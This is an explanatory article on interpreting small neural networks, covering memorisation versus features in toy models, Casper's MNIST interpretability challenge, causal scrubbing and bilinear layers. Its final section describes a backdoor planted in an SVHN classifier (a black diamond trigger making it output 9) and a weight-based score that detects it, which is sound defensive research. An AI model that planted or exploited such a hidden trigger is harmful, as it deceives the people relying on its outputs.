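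Two examples with ten active features each, out of 10,000, have only about a 1% chance of sharing one, so they are almost perpendicular, like separate features. Only one example is present at a time, so they never interfere, which makes them ideal for superposition. The ReLU and a negative bias remove the overlap between neighbouring corners, as they did in the pentagon. But the corners get closer together as examples are added, so the hidden vectors have to get longer to keep them apart. By the calculation used for the pentagon, exact recovery requires a length of about 1.2 for five examples and 22.5 for 100. In the trained models, the lengths grew at first and peaked at about 30 examples.

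To follow the change from examples to features, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the hidden space each example has to itself:

D_i = |h_i|² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

where ĥ_i is h_i scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all training examples, including i. If every other example is perpendicular to h_i, then D_i is 1. For five examples in a pentagon of length 1, the overlaps are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Their squares add up to 2.5, so D_i is 0.4, or two neurons shared between five examples. Putting the columns of W in place of the hidden values gives the same measure for features.

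With little data, the examples had the dimensionality expected of a polygon, 2/T, where T is the number of training examples, and the features had almost none. With plenty of data, five features had a large dimensionality and formed a pentagon, while the model barely represented the other 9,995. With intermediate amounts of data, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean shape, and the error on new examples rose before it fell. This is double descent, in which more data or a larger model temporarily makes a network worse. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the rise in error.

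Learning features reduces the error only slightly. Every example has length 1, so a model that always outputs zeros has an error of exactly 1, and learning five of the 10,000 features removes only about 0.05% of that. The toy model shows that an overfitted network can seem impossible to interpret feature by feature and still have a simple description. It doesn't show how much of the disorder in real networks comes from overfitting.

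### How often a feature has to appear

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment for a comment published with the paper and found the same three regimes, but his numbers differed considerably. The disorderly middle regime began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the pentagon of features appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. The highest error on new examples was around 5,000, compared with 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the discrepancy. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, also found double descent with a tenth as many features, with other loss functions and with a ReLU between the layers. The transition seems robust, though not the exact amount of data at which it happens.

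Jermyn also tested what determines when a model switches from memorising examples to representing features. Stronger weight decay made no difference to the timing, which counts against the idea that the switch happens when the penalty for storing more examples becomes too large. The results fit better with the idea that a model can tell features apart only after seeing each of them several times in different combinations. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the switch came after each feature had appeared roughly ten times, whatever its rarity. For features present in one example out of 1,000, that means about 10,000 examples, which is between the two teams' figures. The pattern was less clear in models with more hidden neurons, so the figure of ten is not a general rule.

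A model can also store both examples and features. Jermyn used a training set of 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The model stored that example and four ordinary features, with the example replacing the fifth feature. When more than five different examples were repeated, the model stored five of them and no features.

A rough calculation shows when repetition should have this effect. Let N be the number of features, p the probability that each is active and A its typical size. Learning one feature helps on about Tp examples, for a total benefit of about ATp. Memorising an example that occurs R times recovers about Np active features each time, for a benefit of about RANp. The second is larger when

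R > T/N

For 30,000 examples (T) and 10,000 features (N), the predicted threshold of T/N is three repetitions, and five were enough. In Jermyn's larger datasets, the observed threshold was closer to 0.4 T/N, while in smaller ones models needed more repetitions than T/N. This complicates the "only if" claim, because a varied dataset with a few duplicates can produce general features and memorised examples in the same neurons.

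### Newer evidence for the mechanism

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, prove a related result for a small network that removes noise from images using one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. If the network has at least as many neurons as training images, and the images are sufficiently different from each other, training could settle on a solution that stores a scaled copy of each image in the weights of a separate neuron. For an image x of length 1 and noise of strength 0.2, this neuron returns x multiplied by 1/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.96, so the network removes the noise by reproducing the stored image.

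When there are many more images than neurons, the weights can capture the main ways that images in a group vary. When the researchers trained such networks on five photographs of faces, the weights were recognisable copies of those faces, but with 10,000 photographs they showed general patterns. Duplicated images still had their own neurons even when the other neurons had learned general patterns, much as in Jermyn's experiment.

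The proof shows that these solutions exist, but not that training always finds them. It also assumes that different groups of images point in partly opposite directions. However, the same pattern appears in large image generators, where a memorised image makes a few neurons respond very strongly and a new one spreads its effect over many. In Stable Diffusion, a detector based on this difference caught 96.1% of memorised images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others.

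These small networks also show that memorisation doesn't necessarily make neurons unreadable. A neuron that stores one face is easy to describe. The toy model is hard to read because many examples have to share two neurons. A digit classifier with 300 hidden neurons and 60,000 training images would have a similar problem if it memorised more than a few hundred images. They would have to share neurons, and a picture of any one neuron's weights would show a blend of digits.

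Theory supports the same conclusion for networks that learn modular addition, which is adding numbers on a circle. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) shows that training moves each hidden neuron towards one of a fixed set of features, which for modular addition are single frequencies. These features remain stable with enough training examples, but with too few the neuron moves to a feature that doesn't generalise. Weight decay also mattered in an experiment with addition modulo 71, where networks trained on 40% of the sums generalised with a little weight decay and failed to without it.

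*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) compares how training data, network size and weight decay affect the time to generalise, across 384 training set-ups for modular addition and division in small networks with two hidden layers. According to its fitted formula, doubling the share of examples used for training cuts that time by about three quarters, doubling the weight decay by about a third, and doubling the number of neurons per layer by 17%. If clear features depend on generalisation, this is a reason to suspect the data before the size of the network when features are unclear. However, the study did not test whether anyone could interpret the neurons.

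The disorderly middle regime may have a counterpart in larger models. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) examines image generators trained on different amounts of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. As the training set grows, the generators move from copying training images to producing new ones, with a peak in between of "spurious" images that fit neither description. Larger models need more data to reach this boundary because they can memorise more. A bigger network trained on the same few examples could therefore be harder to interpret.

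### Odd digits in a classifier with 512 neurons

Olah looked for memorised examples in a real, if very small, classifier: a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST. Nobody knows in advance which features such a network uses, but the training examples are all available. The original measure of dimensionality is unsuitable here, because a memorised digit will probably also activate some general features. Olah therefore used the direction v that best singles out each example:

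D*_i = the largest possible value of (v · h_i)² / Σ_j (v · h_j)²

Suppose three digits have the hidden values (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). All three activate the first neuron, but the direction v = (0, 1) picks out the third digit alone, so its D* is 1. No direction separates the first two, so each has a D* of 0.5. The three values add up to 2, the number of neurons.

Most MNIST images had similar scores, but a few, which tended to be strange-looking digits, scored almost 100 times as high as typical ones. If all 512 neurons are in use, the average score over 60,000 images is 512/60,000, or 0.0085. A score 100 times as high would be 0.85, so each of the highest-scoring digits had a direction almost to itself. Olah was tempted to think that the network had memorised these digits as special cases, but called the evidence "far from conclusive".

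In *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension*, Hobbhahn reproduced the curve of scores and found that networks trained from different random starts ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87. But the curve and the ranking were also nearly the same in an untrained network with random weights, which can't have memorised anything. At least part of the score must therefore reflect how unusual an image is, because unusual pixels produce unusual hidden values in almost any network.

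Hobbhahn expected training images that the network got wrong to have low scores, since it had apparently not learned them, but their scores were spread evenly over the whole range or leaned slightly towards the high end. Weight decay, which should discourage memorisation, hardly changed the curve. The calculation is easy to get wrong, because if the search for the best direction stops too early, the curve still looks sensible but leads to false conclusions. One safeguard is to check that the scores add up to the number of active neurons.

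The measure has a more basic limitation: it uses only the hidden values and ignores the labels and the weights from the hidden layer to the ten logits. A direction can single out a strange 4 without affecting the answer "4". To show that the network uses the direction, one could ablate it and see whether the network's answer changes for this digit alone. To show memorisation, one could retrain the network several times with and without the digit. If the network almost always classifies the digit correctly after training on it and almost always misclassifies it otherwise, it has memorised that digit. If it classifies the digit correctly either way, the features it learned from other images are enough.

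### What the hypothesis predicts for MNIST

MNIST digits vary a lot in stroke shape but little in anything else. According to the diversity hypothesis, a digit classifier's most interpretable features should therefore be parts of strokes, such as bars and loops. Features for exact pixel positions or combinations of strokes should be harder to interpret.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the whole problem. If ten appearances were enough in MNIST too, a stroke found in one image out of 1,000 would be common enough, since it would appear about 60 times. Only strokes found in fewer than about one in 6,000 images would be too rare. Overfitting might then make the network memorise some odd examples, but it wouldn't explain why a neuron has no clear response to common strokes.

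The CoinRun results raise a similar puzzle. The 800-neuron digit classifier mentioned in the first section got 98.4% of new digits right, and CoinRun networks with comparable success on new levels had between 68% and 85% interpretable features. But people don't report that most neurons are readable in digit classifiers with one hidden layer, so success on new examples doesn't seem to be all that matters. Accuracy may be misleading here because the test digits are as neatly centred as the training digits and don't require features that work anywhere else. The lack of convolution could also be responsible, since the CoinRun network was small but convolutional, and its readable features were three layers deep.

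A direct test would separate the number of images from their variety, which the CoinRun study increased together. One group of classifiers could train on 1,000, 10,000 or 60,000 ordinary digits. In a second group, every classifier could train on 60,000 digits, with position, size and background varying more from one classifier to the next. If the hypothesis is right, stroke features in the second group should become clearer as the variation grows, provided the network can still do the task. To avoid two of the flaws in the CoinRun study, raters should see features from all the classifiers in random order, and the number of ratings should be fixed in advance.

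*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) trained four image classifiers on part of ImageNet with and without dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off some neurons during training (here 40%). A program scored the neurons in the second-to-last layer by the 50 images that activated each one most. Dropout made neurons clearer but also more redundant in the two VGG networks, which are an older design, and had little effect in the two residual networks.

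*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compared two digit classifiers trained on the same MNIST images with different loss functions. Neither had a hidden layer, and they reached practically the same accuracy, 92.50% with the usual loss and 92.49% with harmonic loss. With harmonic loss, the weights for each digit looked like a typical image of that digit, and most weights near the edge of the picture were almost exactly zero. With the usual loss, far fewer of the edge weights were close to zero. Weights can therefore be easier or harder to read even when the data and accuracy are the same, so the diversity of the data can't be the only thing that matters. These results don't cover hidden neurons, because the classifiers had none.

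## A small digit classifier reverse-engineered

Researchers have explained and tested the hidden neurons of at least one small MNIST network, although it doesn't tell digits apart. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, invented a secret rule that labels about half of the MNIST images "yes" and the rest "no". (Casper's own labels were 1 and 0, which are easy to confuse with the digits.) Casper trained a small convolutional network on these labels and challenged others to work out the rule from the network. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers in the field had mostly chosen their own models and tasks, so their successes might have come from choosing easy ones.

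### The network and the hints

The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by ReLU and pooling, which shrinks a channel's map by merging neighbouring positions. The resulting 400 numbers feed a fully connected layer of 200 neurons, which feeds two logits, one for yes and one for no.

Entrants had the network and the MNIST images but not the correct answers. Casper gave four hints: there were only two labels, the network got 95.58% of test images right, the rule could be described in one sentence, and a particular image of a handwritten 1 might help. To win, an entrant had to supply the rule and a well-supported explanation of how the network applied it.

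Casper's hidden rule compares each image with the one in the hint by adding up the absolute differences in brightness at every pixel. The answer is yes if this total, called the L1 distance, is small or large, and no if it is medium.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn started work on the challenge at a hackathon. They described their solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023), which Heimersheim posted under the name StefanHex.

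### From a V shape to two kinds of neuron

The network's answer depends only on which logit is larger. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore subtracted each neuron's weight to "no" from its weight to "yes", which gives a single number for how strongly that neuron pushes the answer towards yes.

They then ran the images through the network and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the values of the 200 neurons varied most. Two directions accounted for roughly 90% of the variation. Plotted along these two directions, the images formed a V, with the "no" images at the corner and the "yes" images along the two arms. The 200 neurons therefore carried little more than two quantities, and a high value of either one led to a yes.

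Feature visualisation of the main directions didn't make clear what the two quantities were, but visualising all 200 neurons separately was more useful. Many of the images showed a 1, and many others showed its negative, or "anti-1", which was dark along the stroke and bright around it. The 1 neurons made up the right arm of the V, and the anti-1 neurons made up the left arm. Every neuron that mattered pushed the output towards yes, so the output was apparently no by default when neither group fired strongly.

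The hint image was further along the right arm than any other image in the dataset. The most extreme image on the left arm was a 0, which didn't help. But the visualisations suggested trying the negative of the hint image, which replaces each brightness c with 1 − c. This picture isn't in MNIST and doesn't look like any digit, yet it lined up perfectly with the left arm.

### The rule as a formula

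By trial and error, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn arrived at a score for each image:

s = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5)

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the image, from 0 to 255, and cᵢ is its brightness in the hint image, from 0 to 1. The answer is no if s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and yes otherwise. Of the 60,000 training images, about 17,000 have an s above this range, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it.

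The formula is almost the same as Casper's rule. With both images on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference |x − c| at a pixel is x where the hint image is black and 1 − x where it is white. Both cases equal c − 2x(c − 0.5), so adding up the pixels gives

L1 distance = Σ cᵢ − 2s

and a high score means a small distance. For example, suppose the images have 3 by 3 pixels and the hint image is white in the middle column only. An identical image scores 1.5 and has a distance of 3 − 3 = 0. A 0 with ink everywhere except the centre scores −2 and has a distance of 3 + 4 = 7. The two rules differ only where the hint image is grey, which in MNIST is mostly at the edges of a stroke.

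The formula also shows that two hidden neurons would be enough for this task:

ReLU(s + 7,762) and ReLU(−17,305 − s)

The answer is yes if either neuron fires, so this is another union over cases, like the dog-head detector in InceptionV1. It also explains why the visualisations came in opposite pairs, since each neuron's pixel weights are the other's with the signs reversed.

The rule depends less on shape than the names "1" and "anti-1" suggest. Pixels on the hint's stroke raise the score and all others lower it, so the amount of ink matters too. An image with as much ink as n fully white pixels can't score below −127.5n. Any digit with less ink than about 61 white pixels therefore gets a yes, wherever its strokes are, and none with less than about 136 can be on the anti-1 side.

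The formula gave the same answer as the network for 96.2% of images. The network's accuracy, measured by how often it agreed with Casper's rule on the test set, was 95.58%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn attribute the disagreements between the formula and the network mainly to the network's mistakes, so they didn't expect a simple formula to do much better. That is a good defence of the formula as an answer to Casper's challenge, but the formula is still an incomplete account of the network because it doesn't explain why the network makes those mistakes.

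### Zero was the wrong value

A formula can match a network's outputs without describing how the network works, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next switched off the neurons, first by setting them to zero. They expected this to work because each neuron seemed to detect one special pattern, but zeroing the anti-1 neurons made the network output yes for almost every image.

This happened because these neurons lowered the logit difference (yes minus no) even when they detected nothing. Suppose in this resting state the group adds −3 to the difference and everything else adds 1. The total is −2, so the answer is no. Setting the group to zero leaves a total of 1, so the answer becomes yes even though no neuron has detected anything.

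They then replaced each neuron's value with the lowest value it took on any image in the dataset, which better represents a neuron that has detected nothing. For images on the anti-1 side, switching off the 31 anti-1 neurons in this way reduced performance to about 50%, while switching off the 48 neurons for the 1 made almost no difference. For images on the other side, the effects were reversed. Performance would be expected to fall to about 50% if every image fell back to the default answer of no, since that answer is correct for about half of the images.

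In other small classifiers too, zeroing a hidden neuron shows the effect of what it has detected only if the neuron outputs zero when it detects nothing.

### Causal scrubbing

Heimersheim added a stricter test called causal scrubbing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) to provide a standard way to check explanations of networks. A researcher first states what each part of the network is supposed to compute, which implies that certain values are interchangeable. The test swaps all of these values at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

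In one of Redwood's examples, a network receives three numbers, and a part called A supposedly checks whether the first is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so A's value on one should work equally well on the other. If another part is irrelevant according to the explanation, its value can come from any input. Redwood prefers such swaps to zeros or averages because each swapped value is one that the part takes on a real input. They keep the normal range and variety of values and remove only the information that supposedly doesn't matter.

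For Casper's network, the explanation divided the 200 neurons into three groups:

| Neurons | Supposed role | Replacement value |
|---:|---|---|
| 48 | Detect the 1 | From an image with a similar score if the detectors should be active, otherwise from any image where they should be inactive |
| 31 | Detect the anti-1 | The same, for the other end of the scale |
| 121 | None | From any image |

Redwood's original method allows swaps only between inputs that agree exactly. Few images have exactly the same score, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn allowed a small difference and tried limits from 0.01% to 10%. With limits up to about 1%, the network gave the same answer as before for 93% to 94% of images. With looser limits, the figure fell below 93%.

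The missing 6% or so doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation has some further fault. The formula already disagreed with the network on 3.8% of images, and a swap can go wrong if either the original image or the replacement is one of these exceptions. If exceptions are equally common among both and otherwise unrelated, the answers should match in

0.962² + 0.038² = 92.7%

of cases. If each neuron instead takes its value from a different image, the exceptions should partly cancel out and the figure could rise towards 96.2%. The observed result lies between the two. So the network's departures from the formula may explain most or all of the loss. Plotting the exceptions against their scores would show whether they are merely borderline images or follow some second rule.

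### Which parts of the circuit have an explanation

This modest-sized network provides good evidence for the first claim of "Zoom In". Of its 200 neurons, 79 respond to a property that can be described in one sentence, and the ablations show that the network uses these neurons. The seven arguments about curve detectors in InceptionV1 showed little about how those detectors affect the final answer.

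But 79 neurons for two features is a lot of duplication, and the tests give more evidence about the groups than about each neuron. Some of the visualised 1s also contained stripes, which nobody explained. Redwood Research also warns that causal scrubbing can hardly distinguish two features that usually occur together. If heavy digits tend to be far from the hint image, a neuron that measured the amount of ink might be mistaken for an anti-1 detector. Testing the neuron on a few drawn images with the same amount of ink in different places would distinguish the two.

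The second claim requires more, because a circuit includes the weights that produce a feature. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained only the last set of weights, from the 200 neurons to the two logits. They didn't say what any convolutional channel detects or how the 400 numbers combine into a comparison with the hint image. A fuller account would label those channels, then check that the weights into a 1 detector are positive for channels that signal ink along the stroke and negative elsewhere. Researchers have since recovered the same rule from weights alone, but in a network designed to make this possible.

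Stopping at the last hidden layer also makes a high score easier to get. When Redwood tested an explanation of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, the most general version recovered 88% of the model's performance and the most detailed only 72%. A detailed explanation permits more swaps, and these build up over several layers. Redwood's scale also counts random labels as 0%, whereas guessing would match about half of the answers in Casper's network. If guessing counted as 0% there too, Casper's 93.5% would become 87%. The two measures still wouldn't be equivalent, because Redwood's is based on loss, but the comparison makes the MNIST result look good rather than extraordinary.

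A researcher who helped create causal scrubbing later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. The researcher thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network except toy ones.

### How much the hint and the simple rule helped

Casper later regretted including the image among the hints, because it let one person find the rule by trying things out on the network, without any interpretability work. Casper was still confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. Their own plot supports this, because the hint image was the most extreme one on the right arm, so anyone who checked which image was there would have found it.

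The simplicity of the rule probably helped more. The rule depends on a single weighted sum of pixels, so there was only one template to find, along with its negative. In digit recognition, no single template fits every 4 or every 7, because people write them in several ways. Casper chose the rule without knowing what the network would learn, which removes one kind of selection, but a rule that can be described in one sentence is more likely to produce neurons that can be described just as briefly.

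In a second challenge, Casper trained a one-layer transformer to sort pairs of numbers into two classes. The rule was messier, combining several curved boundaries with a repeating pattern. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network produced its answers, but argued that recovering the rule was impractical because the network hadn't really learned it. It seemed to fill in answers from nearby training examples. Casper accepted this as a solution, with reservations, and took it as evidence against expecting networks to contain neat programs. The result also complicates Nanda's impression that tiny transformers are easier to interpret than tiny image models, since the image model had the tidier solution in these challenges. The rules may have mattered more than the type of network.

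### Ordinary digit classifiers

No explanation this complete seems to exist for a network that recognises the ten digits. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) stated that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had a mechanistic account of how even very simple networks with a hidden layer classify MNIST. The team had expected this to be easier than understanding language models and had eventually moved on.

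The researchers first trained sparse autoencoders and similar methods on classifiers with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Many of the resulting features were templates for whole digits, and each raised the logit of its digit. Often there were several templates for different ways of drawing the same digit. The researchers saw no features for parts of digits, such as edges or loops. Templates would suit superposition well, because an image contains only one digit.

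The team wasn't convinced that the network used these templates, which might just have been clusters of similar images. To reconstruct the hidden values accurately, the method needed either about as many features as there were training images or many active features for each image, and neither looks like a short list of templates. The swaps that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used could test the idea. If a network has a template for 7s with a crossbar, hidden values from one such 7 should work for another.

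Newer work has made it easier to find which neurons matter. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied an ordinary digit classifier with hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons and 95.2% accuracy. Their program takes three images of the same digit and removes neurons one by one, as long as the logits stay close to their original values. The neurons that remain form a circuit. When the program set removed neurons to zero, the circuits kept an average of 20 of the 34 neurons, counting the ten outputs. But only 58% of these circuits still worked for every value the removed neurons could take over a continuous range of inputs. Using average values instead of zeros was no better, at 56%.

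Hadad and colleagues also wrote a version of their method that proves a circuit will work over the whole range. It kept 17 neurons on average, so the guarantee didn't require larger circuits. But 17 neurons is half of the network, used for only three images of one digit, and the method doesn't show what any neuron detects. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) records which hidden neurons in an MNIST network fire for each image, and displays what three of them have learned next to a heatmap of the weights from the hidden neurons to the digits. Such pictures suggest labels for neurons, but the labels would then need the kind of testing that Casper's network received.

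Language models can now read weights directly, but they have trouble with the middle layers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small convolutional classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no way to run them. By its own account, the model read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, it correctly found output weights that separate the four vehicle classes from the six animal classes. When Ahmed renumbered the classes, it still found the group of four but misnamed the classes in it, evidently because it relied on the usual order. It also mistook a network trained on Japanese characters for one trained on MNIST. These were mostly single runs, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

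Writing a classifier by hand is another way to test whether someone understands the task. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write all the weights of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, without seeing any images or running any code. Each time, it designed a first layer that detects strokes, bars, loop interiors and inked regions, and a second layer that compares these with several versions of each digit. This is roughly the design a reader of "Zoom In" would hope for.

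The three handwritten networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, recognising most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82.0%, and training a network of the same size gave 96.7%. Goworek and colleagues had given Astra no data to adjust the weights with, so the low score doesn't show that stroke detectors are a poor design. A fairer test would train one of these networks on the images and check whether its neurons still detect strokes once it reaches 96%.

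## Small networks built so that their weights can be read

GPT-6 Astra's handwritten classifiers had a readable design but got only about half of the digits right. A middle course is to train the weights as usual but choose a kind of network whose weights people can read afterwards. The main obstacle in an ordinary digit classifier is ReLU, because it makes the template applied to the pixels change with the set of neurons that fire. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* by using a layer that multiplies weighted sums together instead of applying ReLU.

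### From products to patterns

In a bilinear layer, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them together. If W and V are the two matrices of weights and x is the image, the layer's output is

(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Neuron a therefore outputs (w_a · x)(v_a · x), where w_a and v_a are row a of each matrix. If u_a is the neuron's weight to the logit for some digit, that logit is

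Σ_a u_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀBx, with B = Σ_a u_a w_a v_aᵀ

Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of pixels, and the entry b_ij of B is the weight on the product of pixels i and j. The order of the two pixels doesn't change their product, so only the sum b_ij + b_ji affects the logit. Replacing both entries with their average gives a symmetric matrix Q, and the logit can be written as xᵀQx, a quadratic form. Each digit has one such matrix, which applies to every image.

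With 784 pixels, Q has over 300,000 different entries, far too many to read one by one. Its eigenvectors give a shorter description. An eigenvector is a direction e that Q only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Qe = λe, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. If each has length 1, they split the logit into separate parts:

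xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each term contains only one eigenvector, so the terms don't interact. Each eigenvector has one weight per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image, like the templates of a classifier with no hidden layer.

Take an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a layer of two neurons, each with a weight of 1 to the output. Neuron 1 multiplies x₁ by x₁ − 2x₂, and neuron 2 multiplies x₂ by itself.

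| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is XOR, although neither neuron computes XOR by itself. The matrices are

```
B =  1  -2      Q =  1  -1
     0   1          -1   1
```

The eigenvectors of Q are (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 2, and (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 0. Only the first contributes, and its term is (x₁ − x₂)², which is 1 when exactly one pixel is on. Because the term is squared, reversing all the signs in an eigenvector does not change its value. An image gets a large value if its ink falls on the eigenvector's positive areas or on its negative areas, but not if it falls equally on both.

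Eigenvectors don't always give the simplest description. A single neuron that multiplies x₁ by x₂ is on only when both pixels are on, but its eigenvectors turn it into

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Someone who looked at either pattern alone would miss that the two cancel when only one pixel is on.

### Strokes and trouser legs

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST and on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues respond to patterns that count against a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be. On Fashion-MNIST, the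 main eigenvectors respond to important edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Anthropic's team had seen no features for parts of digits in its own small classifiers.

A few months earlier, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had used the same approach in a workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*. Their network was about 98% accurate, close to an ordinary network with 800 hidden neurons, so the readable design loses little accuracy on this task. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. But some of the eigenvector pictures only make sense together. The top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to 4s, and a negative eigenvector for horizontal lines across the middle probably cancels this response.

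The training method strongly affected how clear the features were. Without precautions, the eigenvectors put large weights on stray pixels near the edge, where digits rarely have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights and made the strokes clearer. Dropout made little difference, even at rates above 50%. Shifting the digits by up to seven pixels only smeared the stray weights into patches and split stroke features into copies at different positions, which suggests that more varied data does not always make features clearer. However, clarity was judged by eye, and a convolutional network might have handled the shifts better.

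Stray weights of this kind can cause mistakes. Pearce and colleagues took a network trained without noise and, without running it, used eigenvectors computed from its weights to design faint patterns that change only the outer pixels. Adding such a pattern to test images made the network misread many of them as a digit chosen in advance, far more often than a shuffled version of the same pattern did. So even the parts of the eigenvectors that come from overfitting affect the network's answers.

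### Do two digit classifiers learn the same features?

Pearce and colleagues also trained networks of each size five times. The top eigenvectors for a digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, and the similarity tended to be higher for larger networks. In the workshop paper, eigenvectors from a network of width 30 still had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 with those from a network of width 300, and the matching pictures looked alike.

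This is better evidence of shared features than a similarity between representations, because it compares the patterns of pixels themselves. The same patterns also mattered most in each network. However, some of the 0.8 similarity is to be expected, because any two pictures made of strokes in the centre of the image overlap, including eigenvectors for different digits. The similarity between different digits would therefore be a fairer baseline than zero. Separate training runs of a classifier with no hidden layer should give even more similar weights, since its loss has a single lowest point if training penalises large weights. The result supports universality for bilinear networks with the same design and data, but is little evidence of whether ordinary classifiers with a hidden layer are as similar to each other.

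### Casper's rule, from the weights alone

A stricter test is whether the weights reveal a rule that someone else chose. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the labels from Casper's challenge, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had solved using the images and a hint. They computed Q for the difference between the logits for yes and no. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector showed the 1 from the hint, with the opposite sign around the stroke. That eigenvector alone could do the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues sharpened the boundary in ways that seemed to overfit the training images, and they disappeared with stronger measures against overfitting.

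The task suits this kind of layer unusually well. In Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula, the answer is no when the score s, a weighted sum of pixels, is between −17,305 and −7,762. The middle of that range is about −12,534 and each end is about 4,772 away, so the answer is yes when

(s + 12,534)² > 4,772²

A single squared sum with a bias therefore expresses the whole rule, whereas an ordinary layer needs two ReLU neurons. Pearce and colleagues found that this task, unlike their others, benefited greatly from biases.

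Pearce and colleagues say that their method "does not work on the original architecture". Casper's network has ReLU and pooling, so it has no fixed matrix Q to decompose. The experiment recovered the rule from a new network trained on the same labels, but did not explain the convolutional layers of Casper's network.

Even bilinear networks are harder to read when they have more than one layer. In a two-layer network, each eigenvector of the later layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the earlier one. At a width of 300, this gives as many as 90,000 patterns per digit. In practice, the two-layer digit classifier relied mainly on one positive and one negative eigenvector in the later layer. For the digit 6, the positive one combined sharp lines typical of a 6, while the negative one responded to vague 6-like shapes. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg suggest that this helps the network reject digits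 that only resemble a 6.

### A similarity score for whole networks

Comparing eigenvectors one pair at a time doesn't show whether two networks compute the same thing overall. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, introduced a single score for this, called tensor similarity. For one bilinear layer, the tensor is the stack of Q matrices, one for each output. The score is a cosine between two such stacks:

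sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the average product of the two networks' outputs over all possible inputs of random noise, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. A formula gives this average directly from the weights, so nobody has to generate the inputs. The score is 1 exactly when one network's outputs are a positive multiple of the other's.

The XOR example shows why the matrices must be made symmetric before they are compared. One neuron with both sets of weights equal to (1, −1) also computes (x₁ − x₂)². Its matrix B has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its plain cosine with the two-neuron network's B is only 0.82. The two networks have the same Q, so their tensor similarity is 1.

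Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained a classifier normally, then trained it further to classify any image with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. It did so for 96% of such images, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The table shows how sharply several measures separated versions of the network from before and after this change. Each figure is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

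| Measure | Separation |
|---|---:|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but it required already knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and located it in the right digit. The same score tracked a bilinear layer as it learned modular addition, and showed that the weights kept reorganising after the network had started to answer new sums correctly.

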